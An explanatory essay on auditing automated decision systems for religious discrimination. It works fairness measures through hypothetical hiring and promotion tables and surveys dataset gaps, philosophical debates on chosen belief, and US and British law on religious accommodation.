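# Fairness audits when the protected attribute is religion or belief

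## What a fairness audit measures and how religion differs

A fairness audit checks whether a decision system treats some groups of people worse than others. The system may be a program that ranks job applications, a bank's credit score or a chatbot that gives career advice. An auditor needs an outcome that people care about (an interview, a loan), at least two groups to compare, and a measure of the gap between them. The groups usually come from discrimination law, which bars employers and lenders from discriminating on protected attributes such as race, sex or religion.

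Researchers built most audit methods for race and sex. The same laws protect religion, but the methods fit it less well. Religion consists partly of what a person thinks and does, and most employers have no record of it. Some legal systems also require employers to adjust a rule so that a worker can follow their religion, but have no such requirement for race.

### The measures on one hiring table

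Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for warehouse jobs. The form asks for religion, and every applicant ticks one of two boxes, Faith A or Faith B. A screening program gives each person a high or a low score, and the employer interviews everybody who scores high. Suppose too that the employer somehow learns afterwards who would have done the job well. (Real employers rarely find this out about people they turned away, so many real audits never get beyond comparing interview rates.)

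| | Faith A | Faith B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| High score, interviewed, suitable | 80 | 28 |
| High score, interviewed, unsuitable | 20 | 7 |
| Low score, rejected, suitable | 20 | 13 |
| Low score, rejected, unsuitable | 80 | 52 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. It is 50% for Faith A and 35% for Faith B. The *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb, treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Faith B's rate is 70% of Faith A's, so it falls below that threshold. Five more interviews for Faith B would have brought it up to the threshold, and in a group of ten people a single interview can determine whether the rate falls below it.

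*Demographic parity* holds when selection rates are equal across groups. The program misses it by 15 percentage points.

*Equalised odds* holds when the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Here, this means that the chance of an interview is the same across groups for suitable applicants, and the same across groups for unsuitable ones. The program meets neither condition. Of the suitable applicants, 80% in Faith A and 68% in Faith B (28 of 41) got an interview. Of the unsuitable applicants, 20% in Faith A and 12% in Faith B (7 of 59) got one.

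*Calibration* holds when people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. In both Faith A and Faith B, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are suitable, so the program is perfectly calibrated.

*Counterfactual fairness* holds when the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. An auditor cannot check this from the table. She would have to work out, for example, how one of the 13 suitable Faith B applicants whom the program rejected would have scored as a member of Faith A. The usual approximation is a matched-pair audit, in which the auditor sends the system two applications that are identical except for a cue to the protected attribute.

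D = 1 means an interview, Y = 1 means a suitable applicant, S is the score and G is the group. Demographic parity requires P(D=1 | G) to be the same for every group, equalised odds requires the same of P(D=1 | Y, G) for both values of Y, and calibration requires it of P(Y=1 | S, G) for every score. The employer could therefore call this program fair and a rejected applicant could call it unfair, and both would have the arithmetic right. Half the Faith A applicants are suitable, compared with 41% of the Faith B applicants. Whenever those shares differ, a program that makes any mistakes cannot satisfy both calibration and equalised odds.

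A gap on any of these measures is evidence, but whether it is unlawful depends on how it arose. British law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) expresses this distinction in terms of prediction models. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A program that marks down the word "mosque" and one that drops everybody who cannot work on Friday afternoons could produce the same 35%. The American counterparts are disparate treatment and disparate impact, though Sargeant and Magnusson warn against treating the pairs as identical.

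Sargeant and Magnusson also define a conditional form of demographic parity, which compares only people who are alike on legitimate factors. If the warehouse compares only applicants who are free on Fridays, the gap may disappear. That comparison is valid only if being free on Fridays is a legitimate factor, which is a legal question.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, now wants to drop the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected a final action for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and had issued no final rule at the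 time of writing. Other agencies could go on applying the guidelines. Britain never adopted a numerical threshold of this kind, and auditors anywhere can still compute the ratio.

### Belief, affiliation and observance

The table counts people as Faith B if they ticked that box, which records only part of what people mean by religion. *Belief* here means the religious claims a person holds to be true, such as that there is one God or that the dead will rise. *Affiliation* is the religion a person says they belong to, whatever they practise. *Observance* is what a person does because of their religion, such as keeping a day of rest, praying at set times or covering the head.

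Suppose two women, Nadia and Samira, both tick "Muslim". Nadia believes, wears a headscarf and goes to the mosque at midday on Fridays. Samira doubts that God exists and has never covered her hair, but she ticks the box because her family is Muslim and any other answer would feel like a betrayal. The program that drops people who cannot work on Friday afternoons rejects Nadia but not Samira. A program that marks down Arabic names may reject both. Belief and observance can also differ: a devout man may skip his prayers at work, and an unbeliever may keep the Sabbath because his parents did.

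Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects any religion and any religious or philosophical belief. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, explains that employment tribunals decide case by case what counts. Tribunals have accepted ethical veganism, environmentalism and the belief that a person cannot change their sex, and have refused membership of a political party and support for a sports team. There is no official list of protected beliefs, so an auditor has to write one to define the groups in the audit's tables.

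One of those columns has to be "none", because the law in Britain protects people with no religion or belief equally. An audit that compares only believers with each other would miss an employer who prefers believers. Acas also points out that people can suffer discrimination from members of their own religion, such as someone more orthodox or from another sect. If Nadia and Samira share a column, no measure computed on that column can detect a program that favours one over the other.

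People can also convert, leave a religion or keep quiet about it. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over whether this element of choice weakens the case for protecting religion. An answer given on a form five years ago may be wrong today. An applicant who expects prejudice may leave a mosque's youth club off her CV and tick "prefer not to say". The auditor then won't count her as Muslim, even though she is among the applicants with most reason to worry.

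Some churches keep membership rolls, but an auditor working from a form has only the applicant's answer, which depends on the choices offered. *RupeeBias* (2026) audits the economic guidance that language models (AI systems trained on text to generate or score text) give to Indians. It has separate entries for "I am Muslim" and "I am Sufi", but Sufism is a current within Islam, and many Sufis would say either.

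Religion also overlaps with ethnicity without matching it. Many people regard Jews, Sikhs and Parsis as both religious and ethnic groups, while Indonesian, Turkish and Nigerian Muslims share a faith but little ancestry. *FairI Tales* (2025), a test of language models for bias in Indian settings, treats 12 religions separately from 24 castes, 30 regional identities and India's tribes.

### Religion in the standard datasets

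Researchers who develop fairness methods test them on public datasets of past cases, with a column for the protected attribute and a column for the outcome. If a dataset has no religion column, none of the group measures can be calculated for religion. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined which columns the datasets had. They recorded how 142 papers from machine-learning and fairness venues, published between 2014 and mid-2021, used their data. The papers used 36 tabular datasets in 280 experiments, counting each pairing of a paper with a dataset as one experiment. Nearly two-thirds of the experiments used one of three datasets: Adult (income in the US census), COMPAS (risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida) and German Credit.

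They then compared the datasets' columns with a list of protected attributes from eight sources: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the African, Arab and EU rights charters, the American and Southeast Asian (ASEAN) declarations, US fair-lending law and EU law on hiring. Religion or creed appears in all eight sources but in none of the 36 datasets. Only four of the sources name age, yet fairness researchers often study it, so legal importance evidently does not explain which attributes they study.

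Privacy law partly explains why datasets lack information on religion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of such data, and Simson and colleagues accept that this makes audits harder. But most of the popular datasets are American, and they lack religion because the forms used to collect the data did not include it. The US census has no question on religion, and federal law requires mortgage lenders to report applicants' race and sex but not their religion.

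Simson and colleagues reject race as a substitute for religion, even though congregations tend to be racially homogeneous. Religious and ethnic discrimination can add to each other, and racial categories can hide a religious minority altogether. For example, when the paper was written, the US government classified people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white.

Even if datasets had recorded religion, audits could still have missed differences between smaller religious groups, because researchers often merge or drop categories. The COMPAS dataset records six racial categories. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 papers handled them, and found that 53 reduced the data to two groups and one kept all six. If religion were treated the same way, the groups would become "Christian" and "other", and an audit could not report separate results for Sikhs or Jains.

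Such choices also change the results. Nine papers used a dataset on a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, with seven different combinations of dataset version, protected attributes and groupings. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on the data under each combination and ranked them. The average rank correlation between combinations was 0.75 when the models were ranked by predictive performance, but only 0.04 when they were ranked by fairness. Their fairness measure, the "equalised odds difference", includes only the gap in true positive rates, so in the hiring table it would be 12 points and would leave out the 8-point gap in false positive rates. The groupings that caused the disagreement were of age, job and marital status. Religion can be grouped in more ways, so there is little reason to expect steadier rankings.

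The 142 papers are now old, but Simson and colleagues repeated the count on papers from two leading conferences in 2023, this time including data other than tables, and again found no experiment on religion. A follow-up, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), assembled 44 tabular datasets for testing fairness methods. The collections it recommends use sensitive attributes such as race, sex, age, marital status and citizenship, but never religion. It also found that how well a fairness method works depends heavily on how easily the other columns predict the sensitive one. Nobody can measure this for religion in data with no religion column, so the methods' record on race is a weak guide to how well they would work for religion.

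Newer papers have the same focus. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, and describes sex, race and age as the three most studied attributes. *FairSplit* (October 2026) adds photographs of faces but still uses gender, race and age.

When religion does appear in audit data, it is seldom the religion of a person who was the subject of a decision. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) lists it as an attribute of CivilComments-WILDS, a collection of 450,000 online comments. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) makes explicit that the attribute in this sort of data is the religion a comment mentions. The writer's own religion is not recorded. A researcher can therefore measure whether a filter flags harmless comments about Islam more often than harmless comments about Buddhism.

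Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to official decisions in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*. They trained models on Bristol City Council data to predict crimes per 1,000 residents in each ward, the city's small electoral districts. For each of several religions, they split the wards into those with high and low shares of adherents, using the midpoint between the smallest and largest shares, then compared the models' average errors. The errors differed for religion as they did for race, and four standard techniques for shrinking such gaps often failed. But the audit compares wards, so a model can be less accurate in wards with many Hindus without treating any Hindu differently from a neighbour. The shares also come from a census held every ten years, so they become outdated.

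The main change since 2021 has been in audits of language models, where a tester can type the religion into the prompt and needs nobody's records. *RupeeBias* does this with sentences such as "I am Hindu", in English and in Hindi. This makes religion as easy to test as gender, but it tests only affiliation. "I am Muslim" is true of both Nadia and Samira, and the model cannot infer from it which of them needs Friday afternoons off.

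## Does it matter that religious belief is chosen?

Nadia could stop going to the mosque on Fridays, but she could not change who her grandparents were. One long-standing justification for discrimination law rests on this difference. It holds that people should answer for what they do, so nobody should lose a job over a trait they did not choose and cannot change. Lawyers call such traits *immutable*, and their usual examples are race, sex and disability. If traits are protected because they are immutable, the case for protecting religion is weak, because people convert, lapse and decide each week whether to attend.

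Whether belief is chosen becomes a question as soon as an auditor finds a gap between religious groups. Suppose a hiring program rejects applicants who cannot work on Friday afternoons, and Nadia's religion keeps her from working then. The auditor has to decide whether Nadia's lower chance of an interview is unfair to her or follows from her own decision.

### Protection without immutability

Whether a trait is immutable is a poor guide to whether the law protects it. Some unchosen traits are acceptable grounds for a decision. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, give the examples of universities selecting on intelligence and music schools on talent, which hardly anybody objects to. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, adds the minimum working age, which is welcome although children cannot change their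 age. Conversely, people can, at least in theory, abandon a faith, but Western democracies treat religion as one of the least acceptable reasons for turning somebody down.

Some lawyers now call a trait immutable if it would be wrong to demand that a person change it, even if the person could. Religion easily meets this test. Wachter writes that becoming pregnant and practising a religion can both be individual choices, but that it is out of the question to ask anyone to give them up in order to avoid discrimination. Jessica Clarke, in *Against Immutability* (2015), describes the same shift in American courts, where gay rights advocates persuaded judges to count traits that a person should not have to change as well as those a person cannot change.

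Clarke opposes both the old test and the new one. She argues that judges still ask whether people are to blame for a trait, and now also have to decide which traits are important enough to protect. Her hard cases include obesity and criminal records. She would rather have courts look for unreasonable and systemic bias. British tribunals, which accept ethical veganism as a protected belief but not support for a sports team, illustrate her worry because they have to grade people's convictions by seriousness. It is hard to see how they could avoid this, though, since they have to settle what counts as a religion or belief before they can look for bias against one.

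The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan, on whom Wachter also draws, thinks the purpose of discrimination law is to reduce lasting and substantial disadvantage between groups defined by something either morally irrelevant, like ethnicity, or valuable, like a faith. On this account, a fundamental choice can qualify for protection for the same reason as an accident of birth.

Choice still affects how strong the protection is. The European Court of Human Rights regards immigration status as largely a matter of choice, so it accepts unequal treatment based on immigration status more readily than unequal treatment based on nationality, which is harder to change. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius discuss these as "choice" and "non-choice" grounds, and religion has elements of both. Human rights lawyers distinguish holding a belief (the *forum internum*) from expressing it (the *forum externum*). The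 freedom to hold a belief is usually absolute, because nobody can reasonably expect a person to change her conscience. Courts weigh the expression of a belief against other interests, and have weighed the wearing of headscarves against an employer's wish to appear neutral. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius see the protection as weakening gradually as conduct moves further from the belief itself. Attending a religious ceremony is so close to the belief that a penalty for it is hard to accept.

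A screening program seldom has data on Nadia's beliefs. It has her available hours, her photograph and the youth club on her CV. These are outward signs of belief, and the law leaves most room for argument about those. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe an employer who wants nobody in religious dress, so he bans all head coverings and cites hygiene or a neutral image. He then has to meet only the open-ended justification test for indirect discrimination, instead of fitting one of the few exceptions the law allows for direct discrimination. A program that scores availability can have the same effect without anybody intending it.

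### Who should pay for a belief

Even if everybody agrees that Nadia should be free to pray on Fridays, somebody still bears the burden. She goes without the job, the employer pays for cover, or her colleagues work her Friday afternoons.

Political philosophers have debated this question using the idea of *expensive tastes*. A person with an expensive taste needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied, as a lover of fine claret does among beer drinkers. Ronald Dworkin and other resource egalitarians, who want to equalise people's resources rather than their satisfaction, think the claret lover should pay for her own claret. *Equal treatment and exemptions* (McGann, 2012) illustrates one reason with $100 divided between two people. If one gets $60 because the thing she wants costs more, the other gets $40 and can't afford that thing if he later decides he wants it too.

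These philosophers think it makes no difference how the taste arose. A woman whose parents put her on a horse as a small child did not choose to love riding, but she still has to fit riding into her share of resources. They ask whether she can reasonably be expected to do without it. This is a more useful question about religion than whether people choose it, since most believers grew up in their faith and could, in some sense, leave it.

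Critics of religious exemptions treat faith as a preference, like a taste for claret. Where the law requires slaughterhouses to stun animals, they argue, a Muslim or Jew who objects to stunning may have to go without meat, just as someone who eats only organic meat may when none is available. Similarly, a Sikh who won't wear a crash helmet can give up motorcycling, since a biker who wants to feel the wind in his hair gets no exemption.

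Brian Barry made the best-known case of this kind in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He argued that a general rule gives everyone the same options, even if believers turn some of them down. He also argued against exemptions on the grounds that a rule important enough to impose on everyone else is usually important enough to impose on believers, and that if it isn't, the legislature should repeal it for everyone. Guide dogs seem to be a counterexample, since few people mind when bus companies that ban animals make an exception for them. Barry replied that someone who freely embraces a religion would rightly reject any comparison with "the unwelcome burden of physical disability".

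Peter Jones's *Bearing the Consequences of Belief* (1994) makes a distinction that weakens this reply. The *burdens* of a belief are what the faith itself demands, and its *consequences* are what happens when the faith conflicts with somebody else's rule. A Jew who avoids pork bears a burden and would not want relief from it. A Sikh whom the police turn away because their uniform rule does not allow a turban suffers a consequence, and he can resent the rule without regretting the turban. McGann, who takes up Jones's distinction, points out that many deaf people similarly regret how hearing society shuts them out but do not regret being deaf.

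Jones also denies that people choose beliefs as they choose holidays. Someone can pick a trip to France over a yacht, but nobody can simply decide to believe that New York is in Canada. McGann accepts that people change religion, but argues that cost is the wrong kind of reason for doing so. He imagines a pacifist who can afford university only through a military scholarship that commits him to five years in a combat unit. Even if the pacifist reached his views entirely by his own reflection, the scholarship is not a real opportunity for him.

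This argument works better for belief than for conduct. The pacifist cannot stop thinking that war is wrong to save on tuition fees, but he can enlist, and Nadia can turn up for work on a Friday. McGann answers that acting against one's convictions damages self-respect, whereas giving up riding is only disappointing. This psychological claim is plausible for many believers, but it is probably truer of Nadia than of Samira, who ticks "Muslim" out of family loyalty. It also applies outside religion, since a sculptor may feel about her work as Nadia does about prayer.

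G. A. Cohen, one of Dworkin's main opponents in this debate, changed his mind about chosen tastes. In 1989 he distinguished choice from luck, arguing that justice requires compensation for an expensive taste that a person could not help, but not for one that she cultivated. He later came to think that even a chosen taste can merit compensation if the person holds it because she judges its object to be valuable, since nobody can reasonably expect her not to develop such tastes (discussed in Knight 2009, *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*). A convert to Islam would have a weaker claim than a born Muslim on his early view and an equally good one on his later view. Dworkin's theory has a similar difficulty with converts. Jonathan Quong argues in *Equality, Responsibility, and Culture* that it gives no basis for accommodating people who fall behind after voluntarily changing their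 religion.

Quong's own case for exemptions does not depend on whether religious belief is chosen. Cole (2025), in *When Does Balancing Justify Religious Exemptions?*, retells Quong's main example. Jonah, an Orthodox Jew, wants to join a police force that requires officers to work some Saturdays, when his religion forbids him to work. Jeff is a liberal Protestant with no objection to working Saturdays. Quong takes from John Rawls the principle that people with similar abilities and ambitions should have the same chances of success. Even if Jonah and Jeff are equally able and ambitious, their chances differ because only Jeff can combine the career with his way of life. This is true whether or not Jonah chose his faith. Quong holds that justice requires an exemption when the rule affects something as basic as employment or education, and merely permits one when it does not.

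Barry and Quong disagree about how to count opportunities. Barry counts the options that a rule leaves open to everyone, while Quong counts those that a person can take up without abandoning the commitments he lives by. Quong's count is closer to what most people want from equal opportunity at work, but it needs a limit, because Jeff might want his Saturdays free to coach his daughter's football team. It also leaves open who works the shifts that Jonah misses. Cole suggests that the exemption may depend on Jonah's willingness to do overtime, so that his colleagues don't bear the burden. Cole rejects an exemption for religious bakers who refuse to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple, finding that neither the argument from the bakers' integrity nor the one from their equal opportunity succeeds.

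### Jonah and Jeff on the weekend rota

Auditors need something they can calculate, and the economist John Roemer provided it. Models like his divide everything that affects a person's prospects into *circumstance*, for which the person is not responsible, and *effort*, for which they are. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) applied these models to machine learning in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. They stress that "effort" is a technical term for whatever a society may fairly hold people accountable for, even if it involves little exertion.

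Roemer saw that circumstances also influence how much effort people make. He therefore sorts people into *types*, each consisting of everybody with the same circumstances, and measures effort by a person's rank within his type. Two people have made the same effort if they hold the same rank in their respective types. Opportunity is equal when people with the same rank have the same prospects, whatever their type:

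F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π), for every rank π from 0 to 1 and any two circumstances c and c′.

Here u is the benefit at stake and F is its distribution among people with that circumstance and rank. Heidari and colleagues call this the luck-egalitarian definition, after the view that inequalities are fair when they come from choice and unfair when they come from luck. A rival definition, based on Rawls, uses the absolute amount of effort instead of the rank.

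Their example has four job applicants and treats gender as the circumstance and years of education as the effort. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the Rawlsian definition, Alice should have the same prospects as Bob. On Roemer's definition, she should have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their gender, so she may get a better job than Bob.

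The following example extends Quong's case. The police force hires Jonah and excuses him from Saturdays. Every quarter it promotes the three of its ten constables who have worked the most weekend days. A quarter has 13 weeks, so it has 26 weekend days. Five constables, some of them Orthodox Jews and some Seventh-day Adventists, keep Saturday as a day of rest, so they can work at most 13. Jonah worked 12 and Jeff worked 14.

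| Rank within type | Rest on Saturdays (maximum 13) | Others (maximum 26) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 (Jonah) | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 (Jeff) |
| 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |

Ranked by absolute count, Jeff comes third of the ten and Jonah fourth, so Jeff gets the last promotion and nobody who rests on Saturdays gets one. Ranked within their own types of five, Jonah comes first and Jeff third, so Jonah and the constable with 22 days get promotions and Jeff does not.

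The last promotion is then a problem because the constables with 18 days and 10 days both rank second. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, object to Roemer's method for this reason, because the method compares people only within their own group and gives the employer no way to choose between people who rank equally in different groups.

Both results satisfy Roemer's definition as far as Jonah and Jeff are concerned. They differ only in whether the auditor treats religion as a circumstance or as effort. If keeping the Sabbath is a circumstance, there are two types and Jonah ranks first in his. If it is effort, all ten constables belong to one type and are ranked by count.

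Counting it as effort puts Jonah at a disadvantage because of his faith. Even if he worked all 13 Sundays, he would finish behind Jeff unless he also worked a Saturday. The force excused him from Saturday shifts, but its promotion rule penalises him for using the exemption. The fact that he chose his faith does not by itself mean that he alone should bear the disadvantage, though anyone who sees faith as an expensive taste will say he should. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) cites Elizabeth Anderson's objection that luck egalitarians would abandon people who give up paid work to look after dependants, because those people chose to do it.

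Treating religion as a circumstance has the opposite fault, since it can excuse real choices. Suppose the constable with 11 days, who ranks fourth of five among the others, starts keeping the Sabbath next quarter and again works 11 days, all of them Sundays. If nobody else's count changes, she now ranks second of six among those who rest on Saturdays. Or suppose all five Saturday observers also liked to keep their Sundays free, and the most willing of them worked only six. The constable who worked six would still rank level with the colleague who worked 22. Roemer treats the spread of effort within a type as a feature of the type, for which no member is responsible. This makes sense if the low counts come from disadvantage, but much less sense if they come from a preference for free Sundays.

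The ranking also depends on how the auditor defines types. Suppose the constable with 22 days is also Jewish but works Saturdays. An auditor who defined types by affiliation would put this constable and Jonah in the same type, and Jonah would lose first place although nothing about his own quarter had changed.

Religious belief is partly chosen and partly a matter of luck. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a child born into a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics, is encouraged because of it, and so practises harder. Nobody can say how much of the child's later skill is luck and how much is effort. Many people's religion also comes from a mix of upbringing and choice that is hard to separate.

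A more precise classification would treat the 13 Saturdays as circumstance and the Sundays as effort. Jonah worked 12 of his 13 available days, or 92%, and Jeff worked 14 of 26, or 54%. This counts Jonah's choices without penalizing him for keeping the Sabbath. Jeff can fairly reply that he worked two more days. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that employers need people who are qualified, and that someone who would have been qualified in other circumstances is less useful to them. If the promoted officer has to command the Saturday night shift, Jonah's absence on Saturdays is directly relevant to the job. But if the force counts weekend days only as a sign of commitment, the share of available days worked is a better sign than the total.

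Heidari and colleagues take no position on what belongs in which category and assume this has already been settled. Roemer proposed that each society decide democratically, which is a problem for a small religion because most of the voters would be outsiders. Even with a settled rule, employers may lack the data to apply it. Binns notes that the available data typically omit the information needed to judge a person's responsibility. Unless the force records why it excused Jonah, its rota will show the same 13 blank Saturdays for him as for a constable who spent them fishing.

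## The legal duty to accommodate religious practice

When a worker loses a job over a prayer time, a court has to decide who should bear the burden of the conflict. American and Canadian law impose a duty of *accommodation*, meaning a change to a rule or process for one person so that they can follow their religion, such as a swapped shift or an exception to the uniform. Britain and the EU have no general duty of this kind for religion, so a worker there usually has to challenge the rule itself as indirect discrimination.

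### The American duty, step by step

The American duty comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, which covers employers with at least 15 employees. The 1964 text banned discrimination because of religion but did not mention accommodation. In 1966 the EEOC interpreted the ban as requiring employers to accommodate religious practice where doing so caused no "serious inconvenience" to the business, and in 1967 it changed the standard to no "undue hardship". In 1970 a federal appeals court sided with an employer who had dismissed a man for refusing Sunday work. Congress responded in 1972 by putting the EEOC's wording into the statute.

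The duty to accommodate is part of the legal definition of "religion", which now includes observance and practice as well as belief, unless the employer shows that it cannot reasonably accommodate the practice without undue hardship to its business. Under this definition, an employer that turns Nadia down for praying on Fridays, when it could reasonably accommodate her without undue hardship, turns her down for being Muslim.

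A claim for accommodation starts with a sincere belief. Courts ask whether the person really holds the belief, not whether it is true or whether clergy agree with it. Inconsistent observance does not prove insincerity. *Religious Discrimination in the Workforce*, a Maricopa Community Colleges training document, gives the example of Afizah, a college counsellor who covers her hair only during Ramadan and whose belief is no less sincere for that. EEOC rules also protect moral convictions held as strongly as traditional religious beliefs, and people with no religion are covered too. An unbeliever who keeps the Sabbath because his parents did would have a weaker claim, since family loyalty is not obviously a religious belief.

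The practice then has to conflict with something the employer requires. Most disputes concern working hours or clothing, but new kinds of work produce new conflicts. An employee of the University of Kentucky, for instance, obtained a religious exemption from using AI tools.

A claim also requires a request for accommodation, or evidence that the employer acted to avoid accommodating the worker. Workers usually ask, but the Supreme Court considered a case where the worker had not in *E.E.O.C. v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores, Inc.* (2015). Samantha Elauf, a Muslim who wears a headscarf, applied for a job in one of the company's clothing shops. The assistant manager, Heather Cooke, rated her highly enough to be hired but worried that the scarf would break the company's "Look Policy", which banned "caps" without defining the word. Cooke asked a district manager, and testified that she told him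 she thought Elauf wore the scarf for her faith. He replied that any headwear would break the policy and told her not to hire Elauf. Nobody had told Elauf about the rule, so she had no reason to ask for an exception.

The appeals court ruled for the company because Elauf had never told it that she needed an accommodation. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that liability depends on the employer's motive rather than its knowledge. An employer who rejects an applicant to avoid accommodating her breaks the law if she does need the accommodation, even if the employer only suspected it. Scalia's example was an employer who guesses that an applicant may be an Orthodox Jew and so unable to work on Saturdays. An employer who knows that an applicant needs an accommodation but rejects her for some other reason does not violate this law.

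Abercrombie also argued that its rule was neutral because it applied to every kind of hat, so Elauf could claim only disparate impact. Scalia answered that this might have been right if Congress had protected only belief. Congress also protected practice, so Title VII gives religious practice "favored treatment" rather than "mere neutrality". A company may have a no-headwear rule, but it must make an exception for somebody who needs to cover her head for religious reasons.

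Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed. *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores, Inc*, John Vile's encyclopedia entry for Middle Tennessee State University, explains that Thomas thought a company that applies one rule to everybody does not discriminate intentionally, and that such cases belong under disparate impact. The disagreement, which looked technical in 2015, matters much more now that the federal government is abandoning disparate impact.

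The Supreme Court did not decide whether an employer can be liable if it has no suspicion that an applicant's practice is religious, because Abercrombie at least suspected why Elauf wore the scarf. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result but not all the reasoning, would have held that it cannot. He imagined an interviewer who took the scarf for a fashion choice, and thought it "very strange" to hold that interviewer's employer liable. The same question arises when an automated screening program rejects Nadia for leaving Friday afternoon blank, since its data doesn't include her reason. If the form lets her explain, and she does, the employer can no longer claim it did not know. California already has a rule on automated screening for availability.

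### How much hardship is undue

The last step is the employer's defence, which a sentence in the Supreme Court's *Trans World Airlines, Inc. v. Hardison* (1977) made easy to establish for 46 years. Larry Hardison was a clerk in a Kansas City stores department that supplied an aircraft maintenance base around the clock. In 1968 he began to study the Worldwide Church of God, whose members do not work from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday. Moving to the night shift let him observe this Sabbath, but he then took a day job in another building, where he was second from the bottom of a separate seniority list. The union contract gave senior staff first choice of shifts, so he had to work Saturdays. The union would not break the contract, and the airline would not agree to a four-day week. When Hardison stayed away on Saturdays, the airline dismissed him.

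The appeals court thought the airline could have given Hardison the four-day week, paid somebody overtime or arranged a swap. The Supreme Court found that each would have been an undue hardship. Most of its reasoning concerned seniority. To free Hardison, the airline would have had to make a senior colleague work Saturdays, partly because that colleague did not belong to a religion with a Saturday Sabbath. The justices called this "unequal treatment" that Congress had not clearly authorised. They added that making the airline bear more than a *de minimis* (trivial) cost would also be an undue hardship.

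Justice Thurgood Marshall calculated in dissent that paying overtime to a substitute would have cost $150 for three months, after which he thought Hardison could have returned to the night shift. The majority doubted that he could have. But even if the arrangement had lasted indefinitely, by Marshall's figures it would have cost $600 a year, or about $5,000 in today's money, which is a small expense for an airline.

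Lower courts treated the remark about trivial costs as the test. The Supreme Court (2023) listed some of the results in *Groff v. DeJoy*. One court had ruled that a restaurant chain need not hire a Sikh manager, because customers might dislike his beard. Another accepted the dismissal of a woman in a hijab on the grounds that "negative stereotypes" about Muslims might hurt the business. A third decided that Walmart, with annual profits of over $11 billion, would suffer undue hardship if it had to help an assistant manager arrange voluntary shift swaps.

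Gerald Groff, an Evangelical Christian, delivered mail in rural Pennsylvania and would not work on Sundays. When the Postal Service began delivering Amazon parcels on Sundays, he transferred to a station with seven employees that did not yet do so, but Sunday deliveries began there in 2017. Colleagues covered for him, including the postmaster, whose job did not normally involve deliveries. Managers disciplined him repeatedly until he resigned in 2019. The appeals court ruled against him because his absences had burdened his co-workers, disrupted the workflow and lowered morale.

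In Groff v. DeJoy (2023), all nine justices rejected the test that let employers refuse a religious accommodation if it imposed more than a "de minimis" cost. An employer who refuses one now has to show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Courts should consider the particular accommodation, its practical effect, and the employer's size and operating costs. Effects on co-workers count only if they affect the business, and resentment of a religion, or of the idea of making exceptions for one, never counts. If forcing co-workers to work overtime would cost too much, the employer still has to consider other options, such as voluntary shift swaps. The Court did not decide whether Groff should win and sent the case back to the lower courts.

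Suppose Nadia gets the warehouse job and needs three hours off every Friday for 50 weeks. If a substitute costs $10 an hour more, the arrangement costs $1,500 a year. Before 2023, many courts would have called that more than trivial and excused the employer on that basis alone. If the warehouse has a payroll of $4 million, that is less than 0.04 percent of it, and the employer would now struggle to call the cost substantial. A firm of 16 people might still have a defence if Nadia is its only licensed forklift driver and the week's main delivery arrives on Friday afternoons. One employer may therefore have to grant a request that would be an undue hardship for another, so an auditor cannot apply a single cost threshold to every employer.

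*Groff* left *Hardison*'s ruling on seniority in place, and nobody in the case asked the justices to reconsider it. A worker with low seniority may still lose if the only way to give her Friday off is to override a colleague's rights under a union contract. *Hardison* and *Abercrombie* also rest on different ideas of equality. The *Hardison* majority (1977) counted opportunities much as Brian Barry does, while the *Abercrombie* majority (2015) was closer to Jonathan Quong. American law now follows *Abercrombie*'s idea of equality, with an exception for seniority systems.

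### Britain and Europe

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people but imposes no equivalent duty for religion. In Britain, Nadia could claim direct discrimination if the employer rejected her for being Muslim. If the obstacle were a neutral rule about Fridays, she would have to argue indirect discrimination and show that the rule disadvantages both her and other people of her religion. The employer would then have to justify the rule.

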